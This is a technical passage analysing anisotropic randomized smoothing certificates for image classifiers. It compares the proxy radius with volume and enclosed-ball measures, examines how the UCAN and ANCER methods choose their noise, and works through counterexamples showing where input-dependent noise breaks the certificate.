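Hong and colleagues call the same quantity the Alternative Lebesgue Measure (ALM) and note in a footnote that it is equivalent to the proxy radius. Lebesgue measure is the mathematical term for volume. They take the d-th root partly because the volume is awkward to compute. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10^−3465, which is far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent.

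Proxy radii are comparable only between regions with the same norm and number of dimensions, because they leave out a volume factor that depends on both. The cross-polytope has volume (2r)^d/d! times the product of the λ_i, and its proxy radius is r times their geometric mean. In 3,072 dimensions, a cross-polytope with proxy radius 1 has nearly 5,000 orders of magnitude less volume than an ellipsoid with the same proxy radius.

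A proxy radius also does not guarantee safety up to that distance. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, calling ALM an auxiliary metric and the L2 radius the conservative, worst-direction certificate. But their formula for certified accuracy at a given ALM counts an image only if the prediction holds for every perturbation whose norm is at most the ALM. The theorem supports this only for isotropic noise. The ellipse with semi-axes 0.58 and 2.33 has a proxy radius of 1.16 but excludes the perturbation (0.6, 0). On a plot of certified accuracy against ALM, the horizontal axis therefore measures the size of the certified region, not the length of an attack.

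### Volume in 3,072 dimensions

Volume is counterintuitive in a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image. The arithmetic here follows from the formulas above, not from a published source.

Increasing the proxy radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 1.01^3072, or about 10^13, so a huge ratio of volumes can correspond to a small change in scale. Stretching one axis 100-fold multiplies the volume by only 100 and raises the proxy radius by 0.15%.

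Shrinking an axis has an equally small effect on the proxy radius, so the proxy radius is a poor indicator of directions in which the certified region is narrow. In the earlier example, giving one colour value a tenth of the noise of the others reduces the enclosed ball's radius by 90% but the proxy radius by less than 0.1%.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, report differences in certified volume of hundreds of orders of magnitude. Their classifier projects each CIFAR-10 image onto the 450 directions in which the training images vary most, then adds the noise in that smaller space. The projection discards any part of a perturbation perpendicular to those directions, so the certified region is a cylinder that extends without limit in the other 2,622 directions. To get a finite volume, they count only the part inside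 the cube of valid images and compute a lower bound on its volume.

The table shows their median volumes for correctly classified images. The last column gives the radius of a ball with the same volume.

| Method | Median log₁₀ of volume | Radius of the equal-volume ball |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic smoothing | −4377 | 0.51 |
| ANCER without its memory step | −3881 | 0.73 |
| Projected smoothing | −3175 | 1.24 |

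(Without the memory step, ANCER's certificates are not valid, so its figure is an optimistic baseline.)

The projected method certifies a volume 1,202 orders of magnitude larger than isotropic smoothing does, which is a factor of about 2.5 in the equal-volume radius. The two methods had similar ordinary certified radii, so almost all of the gain comes from the discarded directions.

The reported volume hardly depends on the certified radius. It is a lower bound with two competing terms, and increasing the radius beyond a certain point lowers the bound, so Pfrommer and colleagues use a smaller radius wherever that gives a better bound. With 450 retained directions out of 3,072, the best radius is never above 0.073, so a network certified to radius 1.0 would get the same reported volume as one certified to 0.073. The true volume does increase with the radius, but because the bound does not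 reflect this, the reported volumes are weak evidence of resistance to a worst-case attack.

It is still sensible to count only the volume occupied by valid images, because most of an ordinary certified region lies outside the valid range. If 100 of an image's colour values are already at 0 or 1, each can change in only one direction, so valid images fill at most a 2^-100 fraction of any ball or axis-aligned ellipsoid centred on the image. The cube of all valid CIFAR-10 images has the same volume as a ball of radius 13.4.

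### How far the region extends in a typical direction

To see which perturbations volume favours, consider how far the region extends from the input in each direction u. Call this distance ρ(u), and divide the region into thin cones with their tips at the input. A cone that is twice as long is also twice as wide in each of the other d − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to ρ(u)^d. Adding up the cones gives

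V = (volume of the unit ball) × (average of ρ(u)^d over all directions).

The proxy radius is therefore the d-th root of the average of ρ(u)^d. When d is 3,072, the largest values of ρ(u) determine this average almost entirely. For example, if a region extends a distance of 2 in a fraction 10^−900 of all directions and 1 in the rest, it has more than 10^24 times as much volume in those few directions as in all the others together, because 2^3072 is about 10^925.

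For an ellipsoid with diagonal Σ, ρ(u) is r divided by the square root of the sum of u_i²/σ_i². In a random direction each u_i² is 1/d on average, so the sum is on average the mean of the 1/σ_i². With thousands of dimensions it is close to this mean in nearly every direction, unless a handful of very small σ_i dominate it. The typical extent of the ellipsoid is therefore

r / √(mean of 1/σ_i²).

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the mean of the 1/σ_i² is at least their geometric mean, 1/(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(2/d). Taking the square root and inverting shows that the typical extent is at most the proxy radius, r·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d), with equality only if all the σ_i are equal. So among ellipsoids of the same volume, the ball extends furthest in a typical random direction. Stretching a ball without changing its volume lengthens it in a tiny share of directions and shortens it in almost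 all the others.

Suppose half of the σ_i are 0.25 and half are 1. Their geometric mean is 0.5, so the proxy radius is 0.5r. The mean of 1/σ_i² is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, which gives a typical extent of r/√8.5, or about 0.34r. In roughly 95% of random directions, the extent is between 0.335r and 0.351r. The enclosed ball has radius 0.25r.

How far the region extends depends only on how a perturbation divides its squared length between the two halves.

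| Share of squared length in the noisier half | Extent of the ellipsoid | Extent of the ball of equal volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25r | 0.50r |
| 50% (a typical random direction) | 0.34r | 0.50r |
| 80% | 0.50r | 0.50r |
| 94% | 0.73r | 0.50r |
| 100% | 1.00r | 0.50r |

The ellipsoid extends further than the ball only in directions with more than 80% of their squared length in the noisier half. Fewer than one in 10^150 random directions qualify, but the volume gained in them offsets the volume lost in all the others. A random point in the ellipsoid typically has 94% of its squared length in the noisier half and lies about 0.73r from the input.

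The typical extent describes perturbations whose direction is unrelated to the noise. An attacker does not pick directions at random, so the typical extent does not measure security either. The ellipsoid has the same volume whichever perturbations matter, but it is the better region if they fall mostly in the noisier dimensions, and worse than even the typical extent suggests if they fall mostly in the quieter ones.

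The gap between these measures depends on how unequal the σ_i are. For one CIFAR-10 network, Eiras and colleagues found that the largest σ_i was up to five times the smallest. At a ratio of five, the typical extent could be as little as 56% of the proxy radius, but only with an unfavourable split between large and small values. ANCER's average proxy radius for ellipsoids was 9% to 30% above its average enclosed radius, and the average typical extent must lie between the two. The choice of measure therefore has a moderate effect for ANCER. It could change which certificate appears better for a method that raises the noise much more in some dimensions than in others.

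### What the L2 radius leaves out

Volume is also worth measuring because a narrow spike of another class close to the input limits the L2 radius, even if everything else nearby is safe. Eiras and colleagues argue that the L2 radius is useful for assessing worst-case performance but does not show which regions around the input are safe.

They illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. They computed how sharply the score of the true class curves in different directions around the image, then drew the certified regions in two planes. The isotropic ball was nearly as good as the ellipsoid in the plane of the two most sharply curved directions, but the ellipsoid was clearly better in the plane of the most and least curved directions. This is only one image, and one would expect an ellipsoid to do best in the second plane, but it shows the kind of safe direction in which a ball cannot extend further.

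In an extreme case, the linear classifier has weights (1, 0) and ignores the second entry of the input. Raising σ₂ from 1 to 1000 then multiplies the certified area by 1000. All the added perturbations are safe, but comparing L2 radii would show no improvement. Pfrommer and colleagues call volume the natural scalar measure for anisotropic regions and cite earlier papers that used it, including ANCER.

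Ranking regions by volume also does not depend on the choice of units, because measuring one entry of the input in different units multiplies the volume of every region by the same factor. Rankings by L2 radius or typical extent can change. This hardly matters for images, where all entries are brightness values, but data that combine, say, ages and incomes may offer no obvious way to weigh one entry against another.

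Volume is most informative when the larger region contains the smaller one, because the extra volume is then all added protection. Without containment, a region can have more volume but protect much less in some directions. For example, dividing one σ_i by 100 and multiplying another by 101 increases the volume by 1% at a fixed margin, but if all the σ_i were equal beforehand, it also shrinks the radius of the largest enclosed ball by 99%. ANCER's stated objective therefore combines volume and containment: it maximizes the proxy radius while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the best isotropic ball for that input.

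## How is the noise shape chosen?

The ellipsoid theorem holds for any variances, so it doesn't determine how strong the noise should be in each dimension. Existing methods range from a fixed pattern for all images to a separate optimization for every input, and most aim at least partly for a large certified volume. A linear classifier illustrates the effect of this goal, because a short calculation gives its best noise shape exactly.

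### The best shape for a linear classifier

Consider again the two-class linear classifier with weights w, which returns A when wᵀx + b is positive and has the value m at the input. With independent noise in each dimension, its margin is m/√(Σ_i w_i²σ_i²). Multiplying this by the geometric mean of the σ_i gives the proxy radius:

R̃ = m·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d) / √(Σ_i w_i²σ_i²).

Noise in dimension i makes the classifier's value fluctuate with standard deviation t_i = |w_i|σ_i, so the sum under the root is d times the mean of the t_i². That mean is at least the square of the geometric mean of the t_i, with equality only if all the t_i are equal. Replacing each σ_i by t_i/|w_i| then gives

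R̃ ≤ m / (√d · geometric mean of the |w_i|),

and the proxy radius reaches this maximum when σ_i is proportional to 1/|w_i|. Every dimension then contributes equally to the fluctuation. Only the ratios between the σ_i matter, because doubling all of them halves the margin and leaves the ellipsoid as it was.

Isotropic noise gives a ball of radius m/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is √d times the root mean square of the weights. Anisotropic noise therefore increases the proxy radius by a factor equal to the ratio of the root mean square to the geometric mean, which is large when the weights are very unequal. The figures for w = (1, 4) and m = 1 are as follows.

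| Noise | Semi-axes | Proxy radius | Enclosed ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ = σ₂ | 0.243 and 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| σ₁ = 4σ₂ | 0.707 and 0.177 | 0.354 | 0.177 |

The ellipse has more than twice the area of the disc, but the largest disc inside it has a 27% smaller radius. For a linear classifier with no zero weights, any noise shape that is unequal across dimensions shrinks the largest ball inside the certified region. Maximizing volume reduces noise in the dimensions where the classifier is most sensitive, so the certified region is narrowest in the dimensions an attacker would perturb most. If a weight is zero, there is no largest ellipsoid.

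In higher dimensions, the best shape also depends on how one measures the region's size. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution, so the largest is about 3.7 times their root mean square. The table gives three measures of size as multiples of the isotropic radius. The typical extent is again how far the region reaches in a random direction.

| Noise | Enclosed ball | Typical extent | Proxy radius |
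|---|---|---|---|
| All σ_i equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| σ_i proportional to 1/√\|w_i\| | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| σ_i proportional to 1/\|w_i\| | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.89 |

Each row is the best for one of the measures. The shape with the largest volume exceeds the ball's volume by nearly 850 orders of magnitude, but it reaches no further than the ball in a random direction, and its enclosed ball has only about a quarter of the radius. The milder shape in the middle row reaches 25% further in a typical direction, and its enclosed ball shrinks less. Even for a classifier this simple, a large gain in proxy radius can therefore come with no gain against most perturbations.

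For a nonlinear classifier there is no such formula, but the best shape satisfies a similar condition. Raising any one σ_i by 1% raises the geometric mean of the σ_i by 1/d of a percent. When the volume is at its maximum, the same increase also lowers the margin by 1/d of a percent, which cancels the gain. If the margin falls by less than that in some dimension, adding noise there increases the volume.

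The rule does not depend on Gaussian noise. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, in *On Certifying Non-Uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, certify ordinary feedforward networks without smoothing. They look for the largest region in which each input feature has its own bound, by bounding the network's outputs and solving a constrained optimization problem numerically. If we apply that idea to the linear classifier, the box of largest volume has half-widths m/(d·|w_i|), again proportional to 1/|w_i|. Their classifier stays the same when the region changes, whereas in randomized smoothing, changing the noise also changes the smoothed classifier.

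### Fixed patterns for images

UCAN, the method of Hong and colleagues, includes three ways to set the noise, which differ in how closely they adapt to the data. The simplest uses no training. It assumes that the middle of an image usually carries more information than the border, so it puts weak noise at the centre and stronger noise further out:

σ(a, b) = κ·‖(a, b)‖² + ι.

The coordinates (a, b) give a pixel's position relative to the centre, ι is the noise level at the centre, and κ sets how fast the noise level grows towards the border. The norm can be L1, L2 or L∞, so the lines of equal noise are diamonds, circles or squares respectively. The noise has mean zero. In their experiments, Hong and colleagues compare the pattern with isotropic noise of σ = 1 by rescaling it so that the average σ_i is about 1.

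Even a mild pattern needs a considerably higher margin to match the L2 radius of isotropic noise. Suppose the coordinates run from −1 to 1, κ = ι = 1, and the norm is L∞. After rescaling, σ_i rises from 0.67 at the centre to 1.33 at the edge. The geometric mean is 0.98, so the proxy radius matches that of isotropic noise if the margin rises by only 2%. The radius of the enclosed ball depends on the smallest σ_i, 0.67, so matching it takes a 50% higher margin. A classifier may well label more noisy copies correctly when the middle of the image is clearer, but a 50% increase in the margin is a lot to expect. If the object is near the edge, the pattern also adds more noise to it than to the centre.

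### One learned pattern for a dataset

UCAN's second generator learns the pattern from the training set. It is a small network with five linear layers and a constant input, so it produces the same two maps for every image. One map gives a standard deviation σ_i for each colour value, and the other gives a mean μ_i. After training, one could store the maps and discard the generator. A scaled hyperbolic tangent, γ·tanh, keeps the outputs below a limit γ, because very large values would make training fail. Hong and colleagues choose γ for each dataset by trial.

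They train the generator together with the classifier, so the classifier can get used to the noise while the noise adapts to the classifier. The loss has two parts:

loss = −mean(σ_i) − log ŷ(x + ε), or
loss = −min(σ_i) − log ŷ(x + ε).

Here ŷ(x + ε) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class for a noisy copy of a training image, so the second part is the usual cross-entropy loss. The first part increases the noise, and the cross-entropy limits it because the classifier makes more mistakes under stronger noise. Hong and colleagues use the mean version to increase the volume and the min version to increase the L2 radius.

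The proxy radius and the loss are only rough substitutes for the certificate. The proxy radius multiplies the margin by the noise, while the loss adds a noise term to a logarithm. For example, doubling every σ_i from 0.5 to 1.0 leaves the mean version of the loss unchanged if the classifier's probability for the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.60. With that probability standing in for p_A, the certified radius would drop from 1.16 to 0.25. A different weight on the noise term would change which trade-offs leave the loss unchanged, but no weight makes the sum equivalent to the product.

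The mean version also favours the wrong shape. Volume depends on the geometric mean of the σ_i, or equivalently on the average of their logarithms, whereas the loss uses the average of the σ_i themselves. If half of the σ_i are 0.1 and half are 0.9, their mean is 0.5 but their geometric mean is 0.3. At the same margin, the proxy radius would be 40% smaller than if all the σ_i were 0.5, but the loss would be the same.

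The linear classifier shows how much this matters, because its errors depend on the noise only through wᵀΣw. For a given wᵀΣw, the average σ_i is largest when σ_i is proportional to 1/w_i², whereas the area is largest when σ_i is proportional to 1/|w_i|. With w = (1, 4), maximizing the average makes σ₁ 16 times σ₂ and gives semi-axes of 0.970 and 0.061. This ellipse has the same area as the isotropic disc but a quarter of its enclosed radius, so the excess stretching cancels the entire gain in area. UCAN's upper limit on the σ_i would prevent the most extreme ratios. Averaging log σ_i instead of σ_i would remove the problem, since the optimal σ_i for the linear classifier would again be proportional to 1/|w_i|.

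The min version has a different weakness. Only the smallest σ_i enters the noise term, so the cross-entropy alone determines the noise in every other dimension, and less noise usually means fewer errors. This makes the noise isotropic for a linear classifier with no zero weights. With a deep network, some σ_i could stay higher if the extra noise is harmless or helpful, but the loss does not otherwise favor higher values.

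On MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the learned map has less noise in the area that usually contains the object, as the fixed patterns do. On ImageNet it doesn't. Hong and colleagues suggest that the generator found no area that is important in all of ImageNet's varied photographs.

Eiras and colleagues tested a single noise shape in another way. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 1, found the best unequal noise for each test image, averaged the covariances, and used the average for all images. Plain accuracy fell from 45% with isotropic noise to 29%, and the average proxy radius fell from 0.565 to 0.379. They conclude that unequal noise has to depend on the input, because the decision boundary lies in different directions around different images.

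The result is strong evidence against that particular average but weaker evidence against fixed shapes in general. The network had been trained only on isotropic noise, whereas UCAN trains the classifier on the noise it will receive. Averaging also mixes images that need weak noise with images that tolerate strong noise, so some of the loss may come from the noise's overall strength rather than its shape. Comparing the average with isotropic noise of the same strength would separate the two effects.

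### A generator that reads the image

The third UCAN generator computes new noise parameters for each image using two small convolutional networks. The mean network takes the image x and outputs a mean map μ(x). The variance network then takes x + μ(x) and outputs the σ_i. Both use a dense block, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. This design comes from networks that enlarge low-resolution images. The loss has the same form as for the dataset-wide generator, but its σ_i and μ_i depend on x.

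The design goes back to Hong and Hong, who used a single network with two output branches, one for the means and one for the standard deviations. Their loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

- the cross-entropy on noisy copies, which they compute from five samples of noise per image
- |min σ_i − σ₀|/σ₀, which holds the smallest σ_i at a chosen target σ₀
- ‖μ‖, which keeps the mean map small so that it does not distort the image

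Setting a target lets the user directly control the tradeoff between accuracy and radius. Hong and Hong used the same values that Cohen and colleagues had used for isotropic noise, such as 0.25 and 1.0. The σ₀ term constrains only the smallest σ_i, so the cross-entropy determines whether larger values elsewhere remain. UCAN instead increases the noise until the cross-entropy prevents further increases or the noise reaches the limit γ. Its loss does not penalize the mean, and only the same limit restricts the size of each offset.

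For the per-image generator, γ is 1, so no σ_i can exceed 1. Hong and colleagues observe that in their examples the σ_i are close to 1 and the generator compensates with large mean offsets. If most of the σ_i are near this limit, the noise is nearly isotropic, and the mean offsets may contribute more to the results than the unequal variances do. Testing the generator with the mean offsets fixed at zero, and again with all the σ_i equal, would show how much each contributes.

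If colour values run from 0 to 1, a mean map with offsets of up to 1 can turn black into white. The mean network could in principle classify the image itself and add a strong pattern that stands for the class. The classifier, trained at the same time, would then only need to recognize that pattern under noise. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and it would produce a very high p_A. However, an adversarial change could then target the mean network, whose output the certificate treats as fixed.

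Once trained, the generator adds little computation because it runs once per image, while the classifier runs on 100,000 noisy copies. On ImageNet, certification took 27.43 seconds per image with the generator and 27.09 without. Hong and colleagues report that training took about half an hour on one H100, a GPU made for training large networks.

### ANCER's optimization

ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, needs no generator and no new training. It searches for the best σ_i for an existing network, one input at a time. In symbols, its objective is to maximize

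r(x, Σ)·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d),

subject to the condition

r(x, Σ)·min σ_i ≥ r_iso,

where r_iso is the largest certified radius that isotropic noise can give at x. This containment condition rules out the kind of gain that the linear classifier showed. For w = (1, 4), the only noise that satisfies it is isotropic, and the exact problem returns the disc. Any gain in volume under this condition must therefore come from curvature in the boundary, or from dimensions that the classifier ignores.

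Eiras and colleagues describe the exact problem as hard to solve, so they relax it. Their relaxed version maximizes

r(x, Σ)·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d) + κ·r(x, Σ)·min σ_i,

subject to σ_i ≥ σ̄ in every dimension, where σ̄ is the best isotropic noise level for x. The added term is the radius of the enclosed ball, and κ is a positive weight that the user sets (unrelated to the κ in UCAN's patterns). A larger κ puts more emphasis on the L2 radius.

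The relaxed problem no longer guarantees containment. Each σ_i must be at least σ̄, but raising some of them above σ̄ can reduce the margin, which shrinks the enclosed ball. The linear example with w = (1, 4) shows how κ affects the solution.

| κ | σ₁/σ₂ | Proxy radius | Enclosed ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.354 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.340 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 7.5 or more | 1.0 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

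κ must be at least 7.5 to restore the isotropic disc that the exact condition requires. The κ needed depends on the classifier and the input, so a single value can be too small for some images and larger than necessary for others. This may partly explain why ANCER's enclosed ball was smaller than an isotropic one for some inputs on every network tested with Gaussian noise. Eiras and colleagues say that containment does not strictly require the lower limit, and that they kept it because it improved the results.

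For each input, the search proceeds as follows.

1. Find σ̄ with an earlier method by Alfarra and colleagues, which maximizes the isotropic radius by gradient ascent on a single σ.
2. Start with every σ_i equal to σ̄.
3. Draw 100 vectors s of standard noise, add σ_i·s_i to each entry of the input, and average the class probabilities that the network outputs for these noisy copies.
4. Compute the margin from the top two averages, and from it the relaxed objective.
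5. Change all the σ_i in the direction that increases the objective, using Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable.
6. Raise any σ_i that has fallen below σ̄ back to σ̄, and return to step 3, for 100 steps in total.

Step 3 uses the reparameterization trick. It draws s from a fixed distribution and then multiplies each s_i by σ_i, so the noisy image is an ordinary function of the σ_i. If the program drew the noise directly from N(0, Σ), it could not compute gradients through the random draw back to the σ_i. With the trick, the derivative of an output with respect to σ_i is its derivative with respect to pixel value i, multiplied by s_i, and standard software computes this automatically. The same program handles uniform noise, with the half-widths λ_i in place of the σ_i and p_A − p_B in place of the Gaussian margin.

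The search uses averaged probabilities because counts of predicted classes change in jumps and have no useful gradient. To keep a few very confident samples from producing an infinite margin, it limits these averages to between 0.001 and 0.999 before applying Φ⁻¹. Once the leading average is above 0.999, raising it further no longer changes the computed margin, so the optimizer can only gain by adding noise.

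With thousands of dimensions and 100 samples, the gradient for a single σ_i is noisy, so the search probably does not find the optimum. A poor search makes the ellipsoid smaller than it could be, but the theorem still holds because it applies to whatever fixed Σ the search returns.

Because of the lower limit, ANCER's search can only add noise to the isotropic starting point. This makes the growth of its margins more puzzling, since adding noise to a linear classifier never increases the margin. Eiras and colleagues attribute the growth to better alignment with the decision boundary, but that alone does not explain why more noise would help.

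The shapes look plausible, since the strongest noise in Eiras and colleagues' examples tends to fall on the background and overlaps little with the object. UCAN's fixed patterns rely on the object being in the middle, but ANCER does not, because it finds these areas separately for each picture.

Isotropic noise can also be adapted to each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes the noise variance depend on the input because no single value works well at both small and large radii, and proves that the certificate is valid if the variance is constant in a neighbourhood of each input. ANCER's isotropic first stage adapts the noise for the same reason. Some of ANCER's advantage over ordinary smoothing therefore comes from choosing the right noise strength for each image, and only its further advantage over isotropic noise chosen the same way can come from the shape.

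### Why certification needs fresh samples

The margin estimate from the search cannot serve as a certificate. The optimizer has adjusted thousands of σ_i to improve the network's performance on the noise samples it drew, so estimates of p_A from those samples tend to be too high. The confidence bound assumes samples drawn independently after Σ is fixed. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses separate samples to choose the candidate class and to estimate its probability. The risk is greater here because the search involves far more choices.

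Each step also uses too few samples. Even if the classifier assigns all 100 noisy copies to the same class, the lower bound on p_A at the usual confidence level is only 0.933. This limits the margin to 1.5, compared with 3.8 for 100,000 samples.

Eiras and colleagues therefore pass the finished Σ to the standard procedure, which draws entirely new samples. The chance of a false bound is again at most 0.1%, however the search found Σ. This guarantee is lost if someone certifies several candidate shapes this way and keeps the largest region, because each candidate's bound has its own chance of being false. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false bound can reach 1%, unless each bound is allowed only a 0.01% chance of error.

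The search itself requires up to 10,000 additional noisy copies per input, and computing gradients adds further work. On one GPU, isotropic smoothing with a fixed σ took 1.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 109.5 seconds per ImageNet image. Choosing the best isotropic σ for each input raised these times to 1.8 and 136.0 seconds. ANCER took 2.7 and 147.0 seconds, so on ImageNet, choosing the noise's strength added more time than choosing its shape.

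## Does the certificate hold when every input gets its own noise?

The certificate does not automatically hold when each input gets its own noise, because the ellipsoid theorem compares a smoothed classifier's predictions at x and x + δ under the same covariance Σ. A method that chooses the noise separately for each input certifies x using Σ(x). If an attacker later submits x + δ, the method computes Σ(x + δ) from the altered input alone, so it may predict with a different smoothed classifier from the one it certified.

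The frozen classifier uses Σ(x), the noise chosen for the clean input x, at every point where it is evaluated. The deployed classifier recomputes the noise for each input it receives. The two agree at x, but the certificate is a theorem about the frozen classifier.

### A counterexample

In a simple example, inputs have two entries, and the base classifier f returns A when the first entry lies between −1 and 1, and B otherwise. The second entry, which f ignores, always gets noise with σ₂ = 1. For the first entry, the method tries σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 2 and keeps whichever certifies the larger radius along that axis.

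| First entry | σ₁ | Share of noisy copies in A | Class returned | Radius along the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.954 | A | 0.845 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.383 | B | 0.596 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.655 | A | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.356 | B | 0.740 |

At the clean input (0, 0), the method uses σ₁ = 0.5, returns A, and certifies an ellipse with semi-axes 0.845 and 1.69. The point (0.8, 0) lies inside this ellipse, but with that point as input, the method uses σ₁ = 2 and returns B, so a perturbation covered by the certificate changes the answer.

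The theorem still holds for fixed noise. With σ₁ fixed at 0.5, A gets 65.5% of the noisy copies at 0.8, so the fixed-noise classifier returns A there, as the theorem guarantees. The deployed classifier switches to the stronger noise once the first entry passes about 0.37, and its answer changes at that point, which is less than half the certified distance.

Holding the class fixed during the search doesn't solve the problem. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020), the isotropic method that ANCER builds on, requires the optimized noise to give the same class as a starting noise level σ₀. Suppose f returns B between 1 and 1.2 and A everywhere else, σ₀ is 0.05, and the search may raise σ to 2. At 0, both noise levels give A, and σ = 2 certifies a radius of about 3.6. At 1.1, well inside that radius, the starting noise gives B, so the system returns B. The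 certificate fails because the class always comes from the classifier with noise σ₀, but the region is still computed from the classifier with the optimized noise.

### How little the noise may change

The certificate might still hold if Σ(x) and Σ(x + δ) differed slightly. For isotropic noise, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much they can differ and found that the limit is tiny.

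In thousands of dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7, give or take 0.35. Lowering σ by 10% reduces it to about 24.9, so the two noise distributions hardly overlap even if they have the same centre. A worst-case f can then return A for the long noise vectors and B for the short ones. B's worst-case region, which is a half-space when σ is constant, becomes a ball when the noise at the altered input is weaker and everything outside a ball when it is stronger.

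Súkeník and colleagues show that on CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.999, p_A alone cannot certify a pair of inputs if the noise at the altered input is less than 95.3% as strong as at the clean one, however close the two inputs are. On ImageNet the limit is 99.4%.

This limit also applies to anisotropic noise, since isotropic noise is a special case of it. It applies even if only some of the σ_i change, because the opponent can choose an f that depends only on those dimensions. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the limit at the same p_A is 0.908. So if the σ_i of 784 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, about a quarter of the total, all fall by 10%, no certificate based on p_A alone can guarantee the same prediction at both inputs. ANCER's search adjusts every σ_i separately and doesn't limit how much they change from one input to the next.

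Súkeník and colleagues also prove a valid certificate for noise that varies slowly enough. Log σ can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of L2 distance. They set this limit to 0.01 and 0.02, so a perturbation of length 1 can change σ by only about 1% or 2%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that this approach does not notably improve certified accuracy over constant noise. An ellipsoidal version would have to limit the change in thousands of σ_i at once, so its shape could adapt only slightly to the object in each picture.

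They conclude that ANCER and the method of Alfarra and colleagues are not valid, and that the results are not trustworthy. The counterexample supports this conclusion for certificates considered one input at a time. But Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a step meant to repair it.

### ANCER's memory

The repair, adapted from a procedure by Alfarra and colleagues, stores every input the system has answered, along with its class and certified region. After ANCER computes a class and an ellipsoid for a new input, it checks them against the stored entries that have a different class.

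1. If the new input lies inside a stored region, ANCER abstains.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the new ellipsoid overlaps the stored one.
3. If they overlap, it replaces the new ellipsoid with a ball small enough to avoid the stored region.
4. After checking all the entries, it stores the new input with its class and its possibly reduced region, and returns the answer.

Stored regions with different classes therefore never overlap.

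The overlap check starts with a quick test. ANCER encloses each ellipsoid in a ball, and if the balls are disjoint, so are the ellipsoids. Otherwise it needs an exact test. Let the stored ellipsoid have centre a and semi-axes s_i, and the new one centre b and semi-axes u_i. In these terms, the test looks for a t between 0 and 1 that makes

K(t) = 1 − Σ_i (b_i − a_i)²·t(1 − t) / (t·u_i² + (1 − t)·s_i²)

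negative, where Σ_i is a sum over the dimensions. To see why this works, measure a point's distance from each centre in units of that ellipsoid's semi-axes, and square it. The point is in an ellipsoid if the squared distance is at most 1. A point in both ellipsoids must also have a weighted average of the two squared distances, with weights t and 1 − t, of at most 1. The smallest value that this average takes anywhere in space is 1 − K(t). If K(t) is negative for some t, the average exceeds 1 everywhere and no common point exists. In one dimension, the condition reduces to the familiar one that the centres are further apart than the sum of the two half-lengths. K is convex, so a search over the single number t finds its minimum quickly, even for an ImageNet image.

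To shrink the region, ANCER finds the point of the stored ellipsoid nearest to the new input, which again requires solving an equation in one unknown. The new region becomes a ball that stops just short of that point. Finding the largest ellipsoid that avoids the stored one would be much harder. But with a ball, even a tiny overlap removes all the extra volume gained from the anisotropic noise.

The ball must also fit inside the original ellipsoid, so its radius cannot exceed the smallest semi-axis. The formula in the paper's appendix instead uses the smallest diagonal entry of B, the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, but the semi-axes are 1/√B_ii. If they range from 0.5 to 1, the formula allows a radius of 1, while the largest ball that fits has a radius of 0.5. The error is easy to correct and may be only a misprint.

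Abstaining gives a weaker guarantee than the ordinary theorem does. In the counterexample, once the system has answered A at (0, 0), it abstains on a query at (0.8, 0), so an attacker can't get the answer B but can still prevent the answer A. Alfarra and colleagues' original rule returns the stored class A here, together with the largest part of the new region that fits inside the stored one. Eiras and colleagues dropped that rule because it is difficult to find the largest ellipsoid inside another ellipsoid, but a ball would be enough. If the difference between the new input and a stored input with margin r has scaled length s, a ball of radius (r − s)·min σ_i around the new input lies inside the stored ellipsoid, where the σ_i are those of the stored input. ANCER could return the stored class with that ball instead of abstaining.

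### What the memory guarantees

The memory guarantees that every answer the system gives inside a stored region, past or future, is the region's stored class. Unlike the usual certificate, this guarantee does not depend on any property of f, because the system enforces it by overriding f. The system could enforce it just as well for a ball of radius 10 drawn around each new input without any testing. The ellipsoid theorem still matters because it shows that the frozen classifier agrees with the stored class throughout the region, which is a reason to think that overriding the deployed classifier there will seldom do harm.

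The order of queries therefore matters, and an attacker may be able to choose it. The table shows the result of applying both versions of the memory to the counterexample, for the first entry only.

| First query | Second query | ANCER's second answer | Second answer under the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, answered A | 0.8 | Abstains | A |
| 0.8, answered B | 0 | A, with radius 0.06 | A, with radius 0.06 |
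| 0.6, answered B | 0 | Abstains | B |

In the second row, the system has already certified B from 0.06 to 1.54 when the clean input arrives, which leaves little room for A's region. ANCER shrinks an ellipse with semi-axes 0.845 and 1.69 to a disc of radius 0.06. In the third row, B's region extends past 0, so the clean input no longer gets its own answer and, under the original rule, gets the attacker's answer instead.

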